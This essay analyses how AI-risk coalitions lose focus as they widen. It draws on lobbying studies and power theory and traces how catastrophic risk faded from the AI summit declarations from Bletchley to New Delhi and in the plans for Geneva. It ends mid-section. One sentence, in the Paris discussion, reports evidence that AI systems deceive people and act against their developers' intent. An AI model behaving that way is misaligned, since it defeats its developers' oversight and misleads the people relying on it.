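# Priority dilution and agenda capture when AI risk coalitions widen

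## What it means for a priority to be diluted or captured

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or irreversible loss of human control, through misuse, accident or systems acting against human intent. For years a fairly small group of researchers, executives and officials discussed it, mostly in private. Some of them now want to build a wider coalition, but the available partners (trade unions, child-safety campaigners, governments of poorer countries, the AI companies themselves) mostly care more about something else. A coalition that includes them may become strong enough to act on catastrophic risk, but it may also end up working on other things. Priority dilution and agenda capture are two ways this shift can happen, and they are easy to confuse with each other and with an ordinary change of mind.

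### What a wider coalition buys, and what it costs

The AI safety field most obviously lacks votes. Anton Leicht observes in *the devil you know* that there are no "AI safety senators", so an American official who dismisses fears about frontier AI (general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable of their day) takes no political risk. If he dismissed worries about jobs or mental health, powerful Republican lawmakers would turn on him. The industry, meanwhile, has money. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, has reported raising more than $75m and claims to have raised $140m, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match that power unless it allies with constituencies that have power of their own.

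Some evidence from US lobbying suggests that dissimilar partners do help a coalition. Geoff Lorenz examined which interest groups had publicly supported or opposed more than 4,700 bills from five Congresses. He reports in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committee chairs tended to take up bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things equal, and campaign donations had no detectable association with the chairs' choices. Lorenz's explanation is that committee time is scarce, so chairs look for early signs that a bill can survive the later stages, and a mixed set of backers is one. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, found a similar preference for organizationally diverse coalitions in nearly 350 federal agency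 rules.

These are correlations, and a bill that was going to do well anyway may attract a wider mix of supporters. But if they are even roughly right, a committee chair is impressed by backers who want different things, and those backers are also the most likely to bring other priorities with them. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) argues that "strange bedfellows" signal to policymakers that opposed interests have found consensus, and that in return they accept the burdens of acting together and some risk to their reputations. The groups in Lorenz's data, however, were taking sides on a particular bill, and a union can support a bill without raising its other demands. A standing coalition or a summit series isn't tied to a single proposal, so every new member can claim a say in what it does next.

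Partners also bring legitimacy and expertise. In Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society calls it "a flaw" that AI safety has done so little to include the global south, and Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, says mainstream discussion has lacked those countries' expertise and realities. Their complaint has force because a catastrophe would reach beyond the United States and China, which the article says are the only countries able to develop frontier models.

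Where a cause's own money goes can also affect its priorities. Leicht writes in *the flood* that when the AI developer Anthropic decided to spend on politics, it found only a few established campaigning non-profits run by credible political operatives. Money went to the biggest networks, those networks became more influential, and the movement ended up overcommitted to one political bet. A broader movement would have spread its money across more than one.

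How much harm this does is in dispute. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a popular movement would lose sight of the original concern. Most people would join over jobs, the environment, inequality or dislike of technology companies. To keep them focused on the founding subject, leaders would need a stable demand and visible progress, and he thinks AI safety can supply neither. The useful demands keep changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a training threshold of 10^25 computing operations, would by now have an unworkable demand. There is also no published statistic that falls when the risk of extinction falls, whereas a road-safety campaign can use the count of road deaths to stay focused as it moves from seatbelts to speed limits. Neighbouring causes have clearer demands and clearer wins, so they would take over.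 Lawmakers could then satisfy a public that wants "AI regulation" with rules that do very little about catastrophe.

The other camp replies that there is little to lose. Transformer cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, and McCoy expects Congress to legislate for whichever constituencies turn up. Both positions are forecasts. The closest precedent in the argument is the climate movement, which Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab discusses in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. She thinks its varied groups stay together because they share one overall goal, to slow and reverse warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers who write about the singularity have no such shared goal. In *ai safety needs a different kind of movement*, an advocate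 proposes opposition to concentrated power. Many people would support that goal, but a coalition built on it could win everything it asked for without reducing the risk that an AI system escapes everyone's control.

### Dilution, capture and legitimate change

An agenda here is the set of problems a coalition or forum works on, ranked by the attention, money and commitments each receives. The printed programme is only partial evidence of it. Priority dilution happens when an original priority loses attention, money or commitments because the coalition added others, whether or not anyone intended the loss. Agenda capture happens when one partner's power, rather than the members' considered judgement, shifts shared priorities towards that partner's interest. Legitimate reprioritization happens when members change priorities by a fair procedure and for reasons they can state and defend.

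An invented example shows the difference between dilution and capture. Some villages below an old dam form a committee that meets for ten hours a year. It spends eight hours on the dam and two on the valley road.

Suppose a dozen more villages join and bring up school buses, a phone mast and stray dogs. Everybody is polite, and each of the five subjects gets two hours. The dam has been diluted as a priority, because it has lost six hours even though nobody wanted that.

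Now suppose that no villages join, but a haulage firm does, and it soon pays most of the committee's costs. The firm wants a better road, and its manager mentions that he may not renew the contribution. The members still think the dam is the greater danger, yet they give the road eight hours and the dam two. The firm has captured the agenda, even though the committee has no more subjects to discuss than before.

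In a case of legitimate reprioritization, an engineer inspects both the dam and the road, and finds the dam sound but the road embankment slipping. The committee publishes her report, hears objections from the village directly under the dam, votes to give the road eight hours, and agrees to review the decision after the next inspection.

The dam ends up with two hours in every case. The timetable the haulage firm bought is identical to the one the engineer's report justified, so nobody could tell from the timetable how it came about. Real cases are harder to classify because the terms can overlap. Dilution describes what happened to a priority, while capture and legitimate reprioritization describe how a change came about. The haulage firm could have recruited the dozen villages to crowd out the dam, which would be both dilution and capture. The founding members could also have weighed the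 school buses against the dam and knowingly accepted the loss.

### Power over what never comes up

The haulage manager drops a hint. If he had a little more standing in the valley, he would not need to, because nobody would propose a long session on the dam.

Political scientists argued about this sort of power in the 1960s. Sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a small elite ran them, but political scientists, who looked at who prevailed in actual decisions, found that power was widely spread. In his 1961 study of New Haven, Robert Dahl proposed a rough test of influence based on how often a person gets a policy through over opposition, vetoes someone else's, or initiates one that nobody opposes. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this test covers only one of two forms of power. A person also exercises power by sustaining values and procedural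 rules that help him "keep certain issues out of the public domain", and when he is most successful, there is no particular decision for a researcher to study.

Bachrach and Baratz's best illustration comes from Dahl's own material. Dahl concluded that the CAC, a citizens' body in New Haven, was virtually powerless because it neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's. He also noted that the mayor was skilled at guessing what the CAC would accept. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the same record could also mean that the CAC, or the interests it represented, had so much power that the mayor proposed only what it would accept. They added that people who dominate in this way may not know it, since nobody has seriously challenged them.

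A year later, Bachrach and Baratz's *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) named the practice nondecision-making and defined power more strictly. In their account, A has power over B when the two are in conflict over values or a course of action and B complies for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. A man in uniform who halts at a sentry's order because he believes in obeying sentries has not yielded to power, even if the sentry is pointing a rifle at him. Sanctions include promised rewards as well as penalties, so the renewal of a grant qualifies. Since this definition requires conflict, members who drop a subject because they have stopped believing in it have not been captured, even if their decision pleases the largest funder.

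A declaration may omit a priority because someone struck it out, or because a delegate expected the host to reject it and never proposed it. Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of a nondecision fails to distinguish covert control from a general bias in how a system works. This is a serious objection for anyone reading diplomatic texts. A communiqué may omit loss of control because of pressure, because such texts habitually favour growth and inclusion, or because no one thought of it. To show that power caused the omission, an analyst needs other evidence, such as an earlier draft that contained the sentence, a proposal that the chair refused to take, or a participant who admits to holding back.

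### Words, resources and obligations

A priority can weaken at three layers: words (what appears in declarations and communiqués, and how prominently), resources (money, staff and meeting time) and obligations (what members must do).

Words are the easiest evidence of a priority to count and the easiest to change, and they often don't match other evidence, such as spending. By the fourth international AI summit, in New Delhi in 2026, safety was one subject among many, as Transformer reported. The British government, which hosted the first summit, has nevertheless kept funding its AI Security Institute, which studies the capabilities of advanced AI and tests ways to reduce the risks. DSIT, the science and technology ministry, allotted the institute £66m for 2025/26 and plans £60m for each of the four years after that. This is a cut of about 9 per cent followed by a flat budget that inflation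 will erode, but it is hardly a collapse. It is also only one government's plan and does not show what the other summit countries spend. How large the funding looks also depends on what it is compared with. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* places the institute's £240m inside a £2bn package for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, where it makes up 12 per cent of the total, alongside money for computing capacity and a Sovereign AI Unit.

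A priority can lose resources while its official wording stays the same. Velasco argues in *The AI Summit Series* that the most senior representatives cannot engage deeply with several workstreams at one summit, so adding subjects either spreads their attention thinly or leaves some subjects neglected. A declaration could keep its paragraph on catastrophic risk even if ministers spent only ten minutes on the subject.

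Obligations can also change independently of declarations and funding. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 included a transparency regime, and the Trump administration rescinded it, as Transformer recounts. That removed a duty but did not change the declaration on loss of control and other risks that the United States had signed at the first summit, also in 2023. A duty on paper may also have little effect. Gause and Lorenz give the example of Congress authorizing a programme that executive agencies then barely implement. A government may also fund a testing institute generously without requiring any developer to submit a model to it.

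Language about a risk is still worth tracking because it can come shortly before funding. Velasco notes that governments announced the first AI safety institutes ahead of the first summit, and that observers have treated the institutes as a result of the summit series. If the language disappears, that may be an early warning of cuts and is a reason to check the budget and the rules.

### Cause and legitimacy

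Whether a priority would have kept its place if the coalition had not widened is a separate question from whether the change was legitimate. In the valley, the dozen new villages plainly caused the dam to lose its place, but they may have had every right to ask for school buses. The haulage firm's conduct in pushing out the dam would be objectionable even if the members had been about to drop the subject anyway.

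Answering the causal question requires comparison and dates. Legitimacy is harder to judge, because reasonable people rank problems by different principles. Public bodies in health care face this difficulty when they must decide which treatments to fund and cannot agree on a principle. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (2000) proposed that they agree instead on a fair process, in which they publish their reasons, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to the shared goal, and let those affected challenge and revise the decision. Many health systems have adopted some version of this. *The ethical canary* (2024) reports the main complaint, which is that people also disagree about fair procedures and nobody has settled what makes a reason "relevant".

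That complaint is a strong one when applied to catastrophic risk. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser of the New Delhi summit, told Transformer that the conversation had moved on because "the worst has not come true" over the previous two years. Some members of a coalition would accept that as relevant evidence. Others would answer that two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about systems nobody has built yet. A chair can follow a fair procedure and hear both sides without learning which is right.

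## How the host sets the agenda: the AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva

The governments that chair the international AI summits have interests of their own. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain ran the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces how the subject widened from the existential risks of frontier systems at Bletchley to the real-world effects of AI in New Delhi. None of the four declarations created a secretariat or obliged a host to finish what the previous one had started, so each host could more or less start over.

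### What a chair can do

Governments routinely let one delegation run a negotiation, even though they dislike losing control of it. The political scientist Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, thinks they do so because talks without a chair break down in predictable ways. The agenda gets overcrowded or keeps shifting. Delegations hide what they would accept, so they may miss a deal that would suit them all. And the group has nobody to speak for it when it deals with outsiders. States therefore ask the chair to manage the agenda, broker a compromise and represent the group.

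Control of the agenda can decide the outcome. Suppose three delegations must pick one subject for a summit's main session. The first ranks safety above energy and energy above jobs. The second prefers energy, then jobs, then safety, and the third prefers jobs, then safety, then energy. Two of the three prefer safety to energy, two prefer energy to jobs, and two prefer jobs to safety, so whatever they pick, a majority would rather have something else. If the chair calls a vote between energy and jobs, and then between the winner and safety, safety wins, but if the first vote is between safety and energy, and the winner then faces jobs, jobs wins. Tallberg takes this problem from the study of legislatures, and AI summits don't decide by majority vote. Still, a host who gives one subject the main hall and another a side room is also using procedure to settle which subject takes priority.

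Tallberg lists a chair's procedural powers. Over the negotiation as a whole, the chair decides how often delegations meet, whether all or only a few attend, and whether they work from rival proposals or a single text. In each meeting, the chair opens and closes the session, sets the order of the agenda, grants the right to speak and sums up the result. When there is no vote, summing up comes close to the power to declare a consensus.

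Delegations also tell the chair privately how far they will go, so it knows limits that the other delegations don't. Suppose possible declarations are scored from 0, with no mention of catastrophic risk, to 10, with firm limits on frontier developers. One delegation would refuse anything below 3 and another would refuse anything above 7. A chair who has heard both limits knows that any text between 3 and 7 will pass. A chair worried about catastrophe can write a 7, while one who would rather talk about investment can write a 3. Tallberg argues that the chair helps the group by finding this range, and then gets to choose where in it the group ends up.

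If every delegation must agree, few outcomes are possible and the chair has little room to favour its own priorities. How the group picks its chair also matters. Where the chair rotates, Tallberg expects states to tolerate some partiality, because each will have its own turn and no turn lasts long. He thinks they will worry more about discontinuity. The AI summits rotate loosely, but most of the governments that attend will never host one, so they face the discontinuity without getting a turn to promote their own priorities.

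Two features of a summit weaken the limits further. Tallberg's article takes the parties as given, whereas a summit host has a large say in who comes. And if a government dislikes the declaration, it can decline to sign and the rest can go ahead without it. A host can therefore accept a weaker text to get more signatories, or accept fewer signatories to keep a sentence it cares about.

Tallberg's article is theoretical, and he tests its argument in a separate book that deals mainly with the European Union, so applying the argument to AI summits is an extension. He also describes a rival view, in which chairs follow a norm of impartiality because they want to behave properly and because other states stop trusting a chair who breaks it. If that view were right, the AI declarations should look much the same whoever chaired the summit.

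### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain set the subject of the Bletchley meeting in advance, convening it to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU then agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, and named misuse and loss of control as sources of the danger.

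The Bletchley Declaration covers more than frontier risk. It opens with two paragraphs on the benefits of AI for health, education, food security and the Sustainable Development Goals, and a later paragraph deals with the digital divide and the needs of developing countries. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all took part. But frontier risk ranked above the other topics, as the subject of the text's only programme of work, which calls for a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and national policies based on them.

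On the second day Britain met a smaller group. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement of the session's conclusions, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI and xAI. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, is not on the list. Britain, as chair, wrote the statement as its own account of what the participants had recognized, which gave it more freedom over the wording than it had with the declaration.

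Six months after Bletchley, the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text in Seoul, but the agenda had changed. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK Government, calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". It mentions frontier AI when it recognizes the particular responsibility of those who develop and deploy it, but it does not mention catastrophe.

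Governments did more at Seoul than that text suggests. Read alone, it gives the impression that they had half dropped the subject within a few months. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sets out three documents from the summit, including an annex in which leaders promised to cooperate on safety science. In the third document, 27 countries and the EU went further than anyone had at Bletchley. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explains that their ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model gives too much help with biological or chemical weapons. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

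In Seoul, the headline text got weaker on catastrophic risk while the detailed work got stronger. That may have looked like a good bargain at the time, but the detailed work now depended on the next host putting the proposals on the programme, which it had not promised to do. The host even chose the summit's name. At Bletchley, governments had looked ahead to future "AI Safety Summits", but Seoul hosted the AI Seoul Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit.

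### Paris, draft by draft

The Paris statement went through several versions, and enough of them are public to show roughly when it changed.

Preparation began with a working group on governance, co-chaired by Henri Verdier for France and Abhishek Singh for India. It met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe the aim as finding points of consensus from which to map the field. They chose "a broad lens" that included technical standards, safety frameworks and ethics guidelines. This is a sensible way to seek consensus among 52 participants, but it also makes safety one topic among several.

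The earliest known version of the statement itself is a draft seen by the news service MLex. According to Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, the draft committed governments to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary pledges from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version, governments only note those pledges. It also drops any mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, which Seoul had encouraged.

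Hersey gives no date for the early draft. Transformer's *Leaked* contains the full draft of 30 January, which already has the weaker wording, so unless the drafters switched back and forth between wordings, they had removed the monitoring promise at least eleven days before the summit opened. The drafts don't show who asked for the change. The January text also lacks the thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to France, and any plan to work on them later.

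By then there was little time to put them back. Papers of the Council of the European Union (2025) show that the EU's member states authorized the European Commission in December 2024 to negotiate for them, and that the Commission showed them drafts as it went along. It sent them the final version on 4 February. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that a written vote opened the next day and closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour. The unanimous vote is only weak evidence against the idea that France imposed the text on unwilling partners, because a government with two days to approve a finished document, four days before its leader flies to Paris, is mostly deciding whether to object publicly.

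The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the copy member states received on 7 February, differs from the January draft in one sentence of substance. Instead of taking note of discussions in other international forums, the signatories now "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". Singh and Verdier's group had set out to produce such a map, so the last visible edit seems to credit the co-chairs' own project. The February copy also limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, in a footnote that does not appear in the January draft as Transformer printed it.

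On 11 February the French presidency issued the final version, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025). It said participants had come from over 100 countries, a number the drafts had left blank. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* calls the final text identical to the leak. That is slightly wrong, because one sentence was rewritten, but the passages critics had attacked remained.

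Many of those countries did not sign. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries on the day, Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* lists 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories. The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Vice-President JD Vance said in his speech that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also wanted AI free from "ideological bias". Before the summit, Transformer had predicted that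 the draft's language on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability would put off the Trump administration.

Britain's stated reason for not signing the Paris statement deserves some scepticism. The statement does not mention national security, but neither does the New Delhi declaration, which Britain signed a year later. Before Paris, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the United States stayed out, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. Britain may have followed the American lead, but this is a guess. Either way, the refusals did not change the text, because France could adopt it without either country.

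### The organizers' reasons and the critics'

Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit, gave catastrophic risks little room because she considered them "science fiction". According to Transformer, she also said there was "no evidence" for them. When Singh's government hosted, he gave the milder reason that the worst had not happened yet.

Bouverot's is the weaker argument. A host may well think catastrophe unlikely, but fifteen months earlier France had signed a declaration recognizing the potential for it, and the researchers whom the Bletchley summit had asked to assess the evidence published their report just before Paris. Transformer points to mounting evidence that AI systems can deceive people and act against what their developers intended. It also complains that the organizers relegated the scientists' report to a side event while company executives took the main stage. (The report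 had other problems finding readers. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, told its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, that it was very long and that she had managed 100 of the 400 pages in Chinese.)

Many of the critics work on AI risk, the field that lost its place on the agenda. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI found the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the omission of catastrophic risks negligence on an unprecedented scale. Their anger is good evidence that AI risk had become a lower priority, but it doesn't show whether that change was right.

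Claire Fernandez is a more useful witness because she runs EDRI, a digital rights organization, and might have gained from a turn towards present-day harms. She told MLex that the summit had ignored the harm AI does to people and the environment, locally and globally, while President Macron pushed investment, industrial policy and deregulation. If she is right, safety lost much of its place to the host's economic plans rather than to other concerns about AI. According to Transformer, those plans included endless promotion of the French developer Mistral and other start-ups.

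In fairness to the host, the summit did produce an observatory on AI and energy at the International Energy Agency, and a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". Nicolas Moës of The Future Society called the observatory an important step forward and the platform promising, although he wanted much stronger action on systemic risks. Still, governments launched institutions for the host's own subjects but only noted that the pledges on frontier risk existed.

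### New Delhi, and the four texts compared

India organized its summit around seven "Chakras", or pillars, and three "Sutras". The declaration has a section for each pillar and includes two Sanskrit mottoes about the welfare of all and the world as one family. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

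The table compares the four main declarations. The counts exclude each text's title, notes and list of signatories. They include plurals, compounds such as "risk-based" and names such as "AI Safety Summit". The Seoul column covers only the leaders' declaration. The Paris counts come from the Council's copy of 7 February.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
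| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in October 2024) | 10 countries and the EU | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (counts vary) | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD |
| Frontier AI mentioned | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Catastrophic harm mentioned | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Approximate length in words | 1,100 | 650 | 750 | 800 |

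The Seoul leaders' text is shorter than Bletchley's, which explains some of the drop in word counts. Relative to its length, it uses "safety" about as often but "risk" less often. In the Paris text, one of the four uses of "safety" is in the name of the Bletchley summit, and the only use of "risk" concerns false or manipulated information. Neither word appears in the summit texts after Paris.

The New Delhi declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times, comes closest to the old subject in a section called "Secure and Trusted AI". One phrase there may be left over from Bletchley, where governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of what to do about them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Diplomats reuse stock phrases, so the resemblance may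 be a coincidence, but the two sentences fairly summarize how much the summits differed. Governments also recognized a "Trusted AI Commons", which will collect technical tools, benchmarks and good practices, and some of that could be useful safety work under another name.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for information technology, used the words missing from the declaration. He spoke of placing human safety at the heart of AI and of finding collective solutions for its risks, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Unlike the declaration, a minister's speech doesn't need the agreement of 90 governments.

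Comparing who endorsed each text helps separate the host's influence from the guests'. Of the 28 countries that accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't use it. So did all ten countries from the Seoul leaders' session. These governments were evidently willing to sign a wide range of texts, which is when Tallberg expects a chair to matter most, and each text resembles the host government's priorities. That resemblance counts against the rival idea that chairs set their own interests aside. It doesn't prove that the host caused the change, because much else happened between 2023 and 2026, including a change of president in Washington and the arrival of dozens of new participants.

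### What the companies promised

The summit declarations require little of the companies that build frontier systems. Those companies made separate pledges in Seoul and New Delhi, and the two sets of pledges differ even more than the declarations do.

Sixteen organizations signed the Seoul pledges, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the Emirati firm G42 and China's Zhipu. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agrees to assess a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them and give concrete examples. It also agrees to check how close each model is to a threshold and say in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can bring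 the risk back below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

These promises are serious but have large gaps. Each company sets its own thresholds, though it should take advice from its home government and other trusted parties. The promise to stop takes effect only if the company itself concludes that its model has crossed a threshold and that nothing can be done about it. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they explained the change publicly, so a company could loosen its framework and still claim to have kept its word.

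Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies will share anonymized, aggregated findings about how people use AI. Vaishnaw said these would help governments make policy on jobs and skills, the Daily Excelsior reported. The companies will also test how well their systems work in different languages and local settings, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI as participants.

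Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the two pledges as safety commitments, which overstates them, because neither gives a company any reason to hold back a model. They do have uses. Tests in Hindi or Swahili might well reveal dangerous behaviour that tests in English miss, and a government that fears mass unemployment will want the usage data. The five large American firms had all signed in Seoul too, and signing in New Delhi did not release them from what they had agreed there, but the later host asked them for something different and much less demanding.

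It is difficult to say how well companies have kept the Seoul pledges, partly because governments stopped asking at later summits. The Paris statement does not record which companies had published a framework by the deadline, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention the pledges. The monitoring promised in the early Paris draft would have made somebody responsible for finding out. Support for the pledges grew at first. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organizations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The governments' part is easier to judge. Ministers had wanted proposals on thresholds in time for Paris, but the Paris statement contains none.

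### The plans for Geneva

Switzerland became the next host by volunteering. On 28 January 2026 its government, the Federal Council, confirmed that it was willing to host, had the money and had prepared the offer in close collaboration with India (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The final decision was due at the New Delhi summit, where President Guy Parmelin announced it. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

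The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. In August, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the appointment of Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out the plans. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, first to seize the opportunities of AI for prosperity and progress, and second to foster its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The word "safe" has returned, but it now describes how people use AI, whereas the emphasis at Bletchley was on how companies develop it.

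The Swiss government hopes above all to show AI companies that the country is an attractive place to do business, and its second aim is progress in international cooperation, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). It favours some regulation, but as little as possible. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, said this shortly after several heads of technology companies had called for a slower pace so that people could understand the dangers better. He told the newspaper Blick that he welcomed their restraint, but he still wants companies to write most of the standards, and he thinks Swiss direct democracy can handle risks without heavy rules.

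Rösti is also using the chair's control over format. Switzerland will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI and representatives of the previous hosts, rather than heads of state and government, which Rösti thinks will make the discussions more concrete. He may be right, since ministers who know the subject can negotiate details that presidents won't, and previous hosts may remember what they were promised. But heads of government can commit a whole state on the spot, and their presence brings the attention that a neglected risk needs.

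Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that the Geneva summit plans to produce a joint declaration, which governments would develop further a year later in the Emirates. This would be the first deliberate handover of unfinished work since Seoul. The Seoul handover failed because the next host did not continue the work. The Geneva budget is six million francs, which Blick calls modest compared with those of earlier summits.

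After the Swiss government had set its direction for the Geneva summit, members of all six groups in the National Council, the lower house, jointly demanded that it put extreme risks at the centre. They said it was not enough for Switzerland to be a good host and asked for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, as Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, warned that the government was underestimating the situation and that AI could not regulate itself. The centrist Isabelle Chappuis raised automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

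The demand does not bind the Federal Council, and cross-party support is easy to win when nobody has had to give anything up. But the demand does concern the powers that matter here. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* adds that the members want more money for the summit and an explicit target. A published target would let the Swiss parliament hold Rösti to account afterwards, which few of the governments coming to Geneva will be able to do.

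## Whether wider participation caused the summits to change

Catastrophic risk slipped down the agenda as attendance at the AI summits grew. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives attendance as about 100 at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts New Delhi at 300,000 and describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Either New Delhi figure is consistent with newcomers crowding out the original subject, but other changes could also explain the shift. Each summit had a different host with its own industry to promote, the US government changed hands in January 2025, and the alarm that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had time to fade.

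Each of these causes would have produced a different pattern. If wider participation was responsible, attention should have shifted from catastrophic risk as new members joined, mainly to subjects they cared about, and a forum with a fixed membership should have kept catastrophic risk on its agenda. If a host's industrial interest was responsible, the change should have begun when that host started planning, regardless of how many governments it invited. If the Trump administration was responsible, the change could hardly have begun before the November 2024 election. If attention to risk depends on alarming events, it should rise and fall at roughly the same time in many forums, including those with no new members.

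### What the newcomers wanted, and what they got

One argument that wider participation changed the summits is that governments have different needs. Brookings attributes the summits' shift in focus, from safety to the spread of AI, to a widespread desire to share in the technology and a fear that cost, regulation or badly suited systems will shut people out. A government with no frontier developer has little influence over how frontier models are trained, but a lot over whether its clinics use them. Swissinfo's *Medo de perder o controle da IA preocupa especialistas* reported that the Paris organizers also wanted as many signatories as possible for a declaration without binding measures. A host with that aim may soften a text to win over governments that haven't yet seen it.

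Attendance is a poor measure of how much wider participation influenced the summit declarations, because only governments negotiate them. The number of countries accepting the main text grew only about threefold between Bletchley and New Delhi, after an initial fall. In Seoul, the small leaders' session produced the first main text that left out catastrophe, while the larger group of ministers agreed to more detailed work on severe risks. Wider participation can't explain that difference, since the smaller group produced the weaker text.

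Many of the newcomers to New Delhi gained little either. Alanoca and Okolo report that the organizers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. The only all-women panel, where speakers raised this exclusion, got the last slot of the last day in a distant room. Alanoca and Okolo write that sessions on solidarity and the effects of AI on society had never been central to the summits, and that New Delhi seemed to sideline them completely. They want those subjects on the agenda, so they are likely to notice any slight. Still, their account fits poorly with the idea that new participants took over. The governments that wanted wider access to AI did better, as did the companies that hoped to sell it to them.

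### France changed course before the American election

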